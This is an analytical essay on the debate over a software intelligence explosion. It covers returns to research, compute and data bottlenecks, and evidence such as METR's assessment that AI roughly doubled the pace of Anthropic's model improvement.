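Shorter training runs help only if there are new algorithms to train with. Suppose AI systems could do all the research needed to find them, while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Each improvement in software would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which would then improve the software again. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes a wide split among experts. Some expect this loop to produce several years' worth of progress in one year. Others agree that progress would speed up but think something would stop it from exploding, such as the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms or a shortage of compute.

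### A loop with one important number

The simplest model relates the level of AI software, S, to R, all the research effort that has gone into it so far:

**S = R^r**

The exponent r is the returns to software research, meaning the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. The model also assumes that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so the effort they put in each day is proportional to the level of the software:

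**dR/dt = k · S**

Here k is a constant. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

To double S, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from an R that is already 2^(1/r) times as large, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so effort also comes in twice as fast. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the previous one:

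**2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)**

With r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows even though the AI workforce keeps growing. At r = 1, each doubling needs twice as much effort as the last, but the AI workforce supplies it twice as fast, so software improves at a steady exponential pace.

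The speed of an explosion also depends on how far r is above 1. This table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

With r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months, so the pattern would have to break before then. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that runaway growth is harder to achieve than economics-style models suggest, because the time needed to produce each new generation of AI would have to approach zero. Retraining time is an obvious obstacle. The value of r could also fall as the easiest improvements run out, so an acceleration could begin and then fade.

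### How large is r?

History offers a way to estimate r. If research effort grows by a constant percentage each year, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, and then:

**r = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort**

The growth rates here are logarithmic, so if a field's software improves 4-fold a year while its research effort doubles, then r = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

Eth and Davidson used historical estimates of this kind from computer vision and other areas of software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a follow-up, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls the returns "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if compute sets no hard limit. In the simple model, the pace of progress doubles after r/(r − 1) doublings of software, so the five doublings in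 his retraining analysis correspond to r = 1.25, and his range of 2 to more than 10 doublings corresponds to r from 2 down to about 1.1 or lower.

Other readers of the historical record are less confident. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed such estimates in 2024 and found it possible that the returns are high enough, but in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) call the evidence imperfect and mixed across fields. The evidence also suggests that a fixed team of human researchers would progress more and more slowly. That is compatible with r above 1, since the acceleration in the loop comes from a workforce that grows along with the software.

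*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the growth of both research staff and experiment compute at today's AI companies at about 3-fold a year. It combines this with Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that algorithms also improve about 3-fold a year, which gives an r of about 1, the dividing line. But any uncertainty about algorithmic progress carries over to r. At Ho's more recent guess of 10-fold a year, r is 2.1. The paper also cites Gundlach and colleagues for rates of 2.5-fold a year in frontier pretraining and 1.5-fold at small scale, which give r values of 0.83 and 0.37. The 0.37 figure may be the most relevant if training runs stop growing, since many past improvements depended on scale.

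### A ceiling from compute

Historical estimates are also hard to apply to a takeoff because AI companies added researchers and compute together, so the estimates show what happened when both grew. In a software-only loop, research labour could grow a thousandfold while the chips available for experiments stayed the same. A sceptic would argue that machine learning research depends on experiments, which take compute, so past some point extra researchers would just be waiting for chips.

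Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

**Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

Economists normally use the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function to model output made with capital and labour. For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is cognitive labour, each measured relative to its starting level. The weight α reflects the importance of compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute, from perfectly at ρ = 1 to not at all as ρ approaches minus infinity.

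Hold compute at K = 1 and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the formula reduces to:

**maximum pace = α^(1/ρ)**

With equal weights, α is one half. A ρ of −0.2 then gives a maximum of 2⁵ = 32 times the starting pace, and a ρ of −0.5 gives 2² = 4 times. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, although labour still has diminishing returns:

| Research labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.5 |
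|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.3× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 3.8× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 24× | 4.0× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32× | 4× |

If research effort hit a ceiling, software would keep improving, but the improvements would no longer speed up research. Each doubling of software would still need 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If effort leveled off at, say, 32 times its original rate and r were 1.2, each doubling would then take about 1.8 times as long as the last.

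Epoch AI made this objection using Oberfield and Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. That elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ is about −0.4 and the ceiling is about 6 times the current pace. Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold, though Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI got from the ceiling to that claim. He reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

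### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks these estimates are only weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually make them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of 2, but the argument extends them over several orders of magnitude. The estimates also count workers without allowing for smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was 6 times.

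Economists also find values of ρ closer to zero over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent ways of working that suit the larger workforce. Davidson argues that in AI research, fast-thinking AIs might complete that adjustment in days or weeks. He also gives a toy example, credited to Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AIs work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning, simulating an experiment without running it. Davidson doesn't claim that this is practical, and the AIs would need chips too, presumably far more than the experiment would.

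A more important reply is that researchers use compute to run experiments, and an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets them run twice as many at the same level of capability. Better software would therefore increase both inputs to research, labour and experiments, even if the company never bought another chip. If so, the ceiling calculation should not treat the number of experiments as fixed.

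The sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, meaning those close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of these, because the largest runs use the same algorithms, so each near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of the company's compute. Davidson responds that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

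This is good evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't strictly depend on near-frontier experiments. It is weaker evidence that compute hardly matters, because the number of researchers and the compute available for smaller experiments both grew rapidly over the same years. Either could have made up for the shortage of large experiments, and raw compute wouldn't grow in a software-only loop.

Davidson also estimates ρ by asking how much faster algorithms would improve if trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived today. They could run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones early, design better experiments and optimise every part of the software. He thinks a maximum below 10 times the current pace is implausible, and one below 30 times is somewhat implausible. That would rule out most of the economists' estimates, and he settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on his own thinking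 and conversations with AI researchers, and says a sceptic could reasonably accept a low maximum.

Within this range, he argues, the exact value of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That threshold seems a little high, because in the table the two ends of the range already give results that differ threefold once labour has grown a thousandfold. His overall estimate is still fairly cautious. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

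### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the borrowed numbers with an estimate from AI companies themselves. If a company buys its research as cheaply as it can, it will use more compute per employee as compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries. The size of that shift indicates how well compute can replace labour. They collected 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted this equation:

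**ln(research compute / employees) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant**

The constant differs between companies. The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, adding labour can keep raising output without hitting a ceiling set by compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and there is a ceiling.

The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. For every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, well above any value Davidson assumed.

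Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that research depends on near-frontier experiments. They divided a company's research compute by the compute in its training runs, which adds training compute as a variable. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

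The two results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, while training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than salaries.

This difference determines what the loop needs to become explosive. Whitfill and Wu work out when algorithms would improve explosively with hardware fixed, and their conditions can be restated in terms of r. If σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1 (so ρ = 0), r has to exceed 1/(1 − α), or 2 with equal weights, because only the labour input to research is growing. If σ is below 1, new ideas would have to become so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed team of humans could set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

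Both estimates are uncertain because data on research compute was scarce. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would make research compute nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the estimates if the true ratio is constant, because the constant in the equation absorbs the error. If the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

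The second estimate is especially open to doubt. Fixing the ratio amounts to assuming that each company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, but the equation is supposed to show the effect of changes in that number. Davidson argues from history that the number fell worldwide. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

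One piece of evidence counts against the more optimistic result. If the first equation were right, adding training compute to it shouldn't have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero. This suggests that the size of training runs matters somehow, though it is hard to be sure with 27 observations of quantities that mostly rose together.

### Could data run out first?

Even with enough compute for experiments, a new model needs data to learn from. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* covers the dispute over whether a lack of data could slow AI progress, through interviews with Davidson and Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

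Davidson expects AI researchers to generate most of the data themselves. This already works well in mathematics and coding, where developers can check a model's solutions automatically and keep the ones that pass. He also expects AI researchers to find algorithms that learn from much less data. This is possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than the self-driving car company Waymo needed. If a learning algorithm worked across many digital subjects, a small amount of human data might be enough to confirm that it worked elsewhere.

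Reed thinks research depends on skills for which the data doesn't exist. A research lab has to choose promising ideas, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of the knowledge this requires is in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done. Better learning algorithms can't learn from data that was never recorded. Companies could record it, but Reed expects the first attempts to fail and the delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

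People who produce training data report a similar shortage. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for reinforcement learning, says human expertise is a severe bottleneck. One of his projects trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads. Only a limited number of top specialists can design the attacks.

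Reed's main argument is about what it would take for AI to master research, whereas the model with r starts after it has done so. If he is right, the loop would start later but might still accelerate once it began. One of his examples, recording every employee at the chip maker TSMC, concerns hardware production, which a software-only loop doesn't need.

Even after the loop had started, data could still slow it if each new generation of AI needed new information from the world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the narrow capabilities that help find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Only the narrow ones feed the loop. AI systems could therefore get rapidly better at optimising algorithms, using data they can generate and check, even if a lack of real-world experience held back their progress in medicine or management. The paper also distinguishes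 better filtering of pretraining text, which is probably a one-off gain, from practice environments for reinforcement learning, which AI systems could help build.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

The simple model assumes that doubling the software doubles the research effort. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, among them Whitfill and Wu, replace this assumption in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with quantities that companies could measure. The strength of the loop is a product:

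**loop strength = r × E × G**

E is the proportional rise in research effort when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. G is the number of points models gain when algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient. If E times G is above 1, progress accelerates without more human staff or hardware, which Cunningham and his co-authors call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows unless people keep adding staff or compute.

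They estimate G at 6.5 from how the index has risen with training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent increase in compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency then adds about 4.5 points. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself if E is above 1/6.5, meaning that each point adds more than about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

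For comparison, Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.6. In the simple model, doubling the software would then raise research effort about 1.5 times, but with r = 1 it has to double.

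Cunningham and his co-authors think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high. They also note that faster engineers don't speed up all of research by the same factor, because labour is only one of its inputs. On the other hand, their r of 1 uses one of the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. Changing these two inputs moves the answer to either side of the threshold. The table uses an estimate they cite that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, and it treats an input's share of costs as its share of the effect on research, as their own method does:

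| Algorithmic progress per year | What becomes 4 times as productive | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (their calibration) | All research effort | 0.6 |
| 10× | All research effort | 1.2 |
| 3× | Labour only | 0.2 |
| 10× | Labour only | 0.4 |

The second row would mean that a self-sustaining acceleration had already begun, but it combines a high estimate of algorithmic progress with a highly doubtful productivity figure. The labour-only rows are more plausible, and in them the loop is well below the threshold.

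Ramez Naam, a futurist who is normally optimistic about technology, reaches a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He calculates from current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. He illustrates this with a chart based on Cunningham and his co-authors' model. Under that model, the loop in the third row of the table would have to be about 5 times stronger, the low end of his range. If r is 1 and G is 6.5, his full range implies that the 16 points between the two Claude models multiplied total research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. Naam expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with other technologies, but without a sudden explosion. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

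The loop could be strong in one part of research and weak in the rest. Suppose two processes each take half the compute in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes the whole run 1.8 times as efficient, and even an unlimited improvement could only double the run's efficiency. Cunningham and his co-authors call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls because of the part that AI can't improve. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with choosing a new architecture.

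In an experiment by METR researchers, AI agents quickly hit diminishing returns when trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost more at the start, about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence of how better models would do.

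In a research note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call their calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The link they consider most uncertain is how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which the staff survey is supposed to reveal.

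### What a doubling of software buys

Much of the gap between these low figures and the optimists' expectations comes from different assumptions about how much of the research AI does. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total research labour is the human researchers plus the AI copies that the chips can run. Software that doubles the number of copies raises that total by 10% if they supply a tenth of the labour, 50% if they supply half, and 100% if they supply all of it. A feedback loop that looks weak while people do most of the work could therefore become several times stronger as AI takes over, without any change in r. Relatedly, Cunningham and his co-authors say that E is probably rising. Naam asks whether even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress, which current data can't settle.

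Even if AI research were fully automated, limited compute for experiments could still slow it. Davidson's case depends on better algorithms multiplying experiments as well as researchers. If they do, doubling software efficiency doubles both inputs and therefore research effort, and an explosion requires only that r stay above 1. But if experiments must grow with the largest training runs to stay useful, better algorithms add researchers without adding experiments, and even a large r would not sustain the acceleration for long.

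An experiment could test this more directly than data on salaries and chip prices. A company could give some research teams more compute and others more labour, then compare their progress. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of human researchers. A company could also ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, which would cost even less.

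## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

Until companies run such experiments, outsiders have to judge how strong the feedback loop is from company records. METR released the most detailed study of such records on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. It also concluded that Anthropic's own use of AI was probably the main reason, though the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the speed-up.

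### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts quoted by thezvi, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic and data efficiency, training compute figures, staff numbers, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 employees. They didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

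The main public result compares how fast Anthropic's models improved on the AECI before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the index roughly tracks the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its slope means squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute, for example from 10-fold to 100-fold.

METR's overall judgement is less precise than the statistical interval. Most of the staff on the project settled on about 2, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

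Anthropic's own public estimates had been a little lower. Its August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed it.

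Two later estimates come from system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. thezvi puts the estimate in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

After ruling out faster growth in training compute, METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez summarises the argument in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*: more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted. That seems reasonable, but several breakthroughs in a row at one company could also sustain an acceleration, and outsiders can't see how METR ruled this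 out.

Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, and most of METR's strongest evidence, from a roughly 100-page report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

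METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Its independence is also limited. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR gets this kind of access only if companies choose to give it. But METR's conclusion wasn't especially comfortable for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace.

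The true speed-up could be smaller than METR's estimate because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. But METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen again recently and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

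### Why the public index looks steadier

The public ECI shows no comparable change over the past year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Growth in the ECI did speed up in 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI links this to reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump and then improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models.

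The ECI trend follows the best released model from any company, while the AECI trend follows only Anthropic's models. One company's acceleration therefore affects the ECI trend only if that company takes the lead. If Anthropic started behind its rivals and then caught up, the AECI trend could steepen while the ECI trend stayed the same. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models is consistent with this.

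Catching up probably can't explain the whole difference. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) reads a recent trend of about 29 points a year from METR's chart. If a point means about the same on both indices, Anthropic would gain 15 points in a year on an industry moving at 14 points a year, which is about a year of industry progress. Anthropic was probably not that far behind its rivals in October 2025. Its earlier progress wasn't obviously slow either, since its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gave a slope of about 13.6 points a year for models up to Opus 4.6, close to the industry's rate.

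Unreleased models account for some of the rest, because the ECI can't include them. But their effect is limited, since Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest ones. The choice of benchmarks may matter more. Todd notes that the AECI probably draws on a larger set of internal tests. These may leave more room for improvement than the public ones, but Anthropic may also focus its training on the kinds of task they measure.

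The AECI scores could also reflect a jump followed by a smaller change in slope. Claude Mythos scored about 5.8 points above the old trend, perhaps because of an unusual increase in training compute. A year of growth at 29 points instead of about 15 adds about 14 points, so the Mythos jump could account for roughly two-fifths of the extra progress. Without it, the speed-up would be about 1.5 times. dprkay's fit, with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, gives 1.63. These are rough calculations on few models, and METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump, but they show that the estimated size of the lasting acceleration depends on how analysts treat one model.

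Robin Hanson also questions the doubling in Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, where he lists other interpretations, including a one-time jump, training aimed at the metrics, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. The last is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can get more from the same total by dividing it differently. Hanson adds that even real gains in maths and coding might not carry over to most other work.

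### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the labour required from the overall pace. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Let c be the growth rate of training compute and a the growth rate of the compute multiplier, both as logarithms, so that effective compute grows at c + a. Suppose that training compute keeps growing at the same rate while overall growth doubles. If algorithms improve x times as fast as before, then:

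**c + x · a = 2 · (c + a)**

**x = 2 + c/a**

If compute and algorithms each used to grow 3-fold a year, c/a is 1 and algorithms must now improve 3 times as fast, which raises their yearly gain from 3-fold to 27-fold. If algorithms used to improve 10-fold a year and compute grew 3-fold, c/a is about 0.5 and algorithms must now improve about 2.5 times as fast. These two cases reproduce Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

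The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

**pace of algorithmic progress = √labour × √experiment compute**

If experiment compute follows its old trend, the labour required rises with the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra's third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI contributed much, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI must provide a growing boost just to hold the new pace. She guesses that after several months the boost is about 10-fold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

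Cotra compares a tenfold boost to every researcher experiencing ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

### Testing the inference

Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. For an overall speed-up of s, the first step becomes x = s + (s − 1) · c/a. The table takes c/a between 0.5 and 1 and leaves out the third step:

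| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.5× to 1.6× | 2× to 3× |
| 1.4× (with other companies' models) | 1.6× to 1.8× | 3× |
| 1.9× (central AECI estimate) | 2.4× to 2.8× | 6× to 8× |
| 3× (high end of METR's judgement) | 4× to 5× | 16× to 25× |

The equal weights are another guess. If labour's weight were a third, in line with salaries' share of development costs, doubling overall progress would require 16 to 27 times as much labour, which is the cube of the speed-up in algorithms. The requirement would also be higher if labour were a poor substitute for compute. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.5, for example, it would be 14 to 42 times as much labour.

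The allowance for harder ideas can raise the answer further still. Suppose that research effort would have tripled every year without AI, as it roughly has at AI companies. In the simple model with r, keeping algorithms at x times their old pace for t years then requires this much more research effort than usual:

**extra effort = x · 3^((x − 1) · t)**

Holding twice the old pace for half a year takes 3.5 times the usual effort. Squaring that gives 12 times the usual labour, which is close to Cotra's 10. Holding the same pace for a full year takes 36 times the labour, and holding 3 times the old pace for half a year takes 9 times the effort and 81 times the labour. Cotra's figure is therefore near the bottom of what her own assumptions allow. A 36-fold or 81-fold gain in labour seems implausible for AI that mostly assists people, so either the acceleration is smaller or something besides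 labour contributed to it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that experiment compute contributed. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, they can write code for many more experiments, and a sensible company will buy or reassign chips to run them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but this doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

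**software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45**

If both inputs rise by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit and compute gets 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in that ratio gives 44% to AI and 36% to experiment compute, with the remaining 20% still going to other causes. Squaring is also unnecessary in this case, because making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes only 2.5 to 3 times the labour when compute grows with it, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

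Tadepalli infers the growth in Anthropic's experiment compute from the company's incentives, without figures for the chips it used. He also assumes that Anthropic can get more compute at a constant cost per unit. If chips are scarce, Anthropic would have added fewer of them, and AI would account for more of the extra progress. But by his calculation, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made experiments easier to run, AI was also indirectly responsible for the progress those chips produced. The distinction between direct and indirect effects matters for a takeoff with fixed hardware, because a company could not keep adding chips in this way.

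In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers a second explanation, that progress became easier for a while. Reinforcement learning opened up new ways to improve models, so a given amount of research may have produced larger gains than before. In the simple model, this is a temporary rise in r. He thinks this temporary rise explains some of the recent acceleration.

Davidson still takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but he is more cautious about what happens after that. He argues that a doubling of progress from extra labour rules out the tightest compute bottlenecks economists have proposed, but that a bottleneck could still appear later and future gains might depend on larger training runs. His case against the tightest bottlenecks is weaker if Tadepalli is right. If Anthropic expanded experiment compute along with labour, its experience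 is weaker evidence of what labour could achieve alone.

### What researchers say and do

A more direct approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said that AI made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The result is close to Cotra's figure of 10, which she calls surprising.

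According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. METR had learned from its own experiment to distrust such answers. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced software developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 of their real tasks, according to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it.

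That result is out of date. METR (2026) said in a February update that developers were probably getting more of a speed-up from AI by then, but it couldn't measure the change reliably. Developers who run several agents at once can't easily say how long each task took. The trial still shows that people can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

Self-reports may also exaggerate AI's effect because they measure speed on the wrong tasks. In its survey of AI users, METR (2026) distinguishes between speed, how much faster tasks get done, and value, what a person or team would find useful. Suppose a researcher uses AI to make a set of charts in 10 minutes that would have taken two hours by hand. That is a 12-fold gain in speed, but without AI the researcher might have skipped the charts. METR has also questioned survey evidence that points the other way. When Anthropic used a staff survey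 to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of automating research, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Anthropic's code records, which don't depend on anyone's impressions, show that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate what the increase implies for research as a whole. He assumed that each line was as useful as before and allowed for the other parts of a researcher's job. Every model he tried gave a gain of more than 2-fold from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and the estimated gain would be smaller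 if the agents wrote longer or less valuable code.

More revealingly, OpenAI has asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, reported in *Research acceleration*, were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply its labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The compute answer implies a multiplier of about 1.4, if labour and compute are given equal weight. A researcher who believed that agents multiplied the team's labour by ten should have been willing to give up 90% of its headcount.

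These figures aren't directly comparable to the ones from Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers may have assumed they could still use weaker agents, and the two companies use different models. People may also be reluctant to say they would give up colleagues. But the gap between 1.7 and 12 is so large that I suspect the form of the question explains much of it. A gain of 2 to 5 times in useful research labour would fit more of the evidence than a gain of 10 times, especially if Anthropic also expanded its experiments.

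OpenAI's researchers logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human day in August, but this figure doesn't show that the work was worth three times as much. Tunguz (2026), in *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, suggests that it may largely reflect software that keeps running while people are asleep.

### Work that AI does on its own

Anthropic employees told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in their ratings could affect the result.

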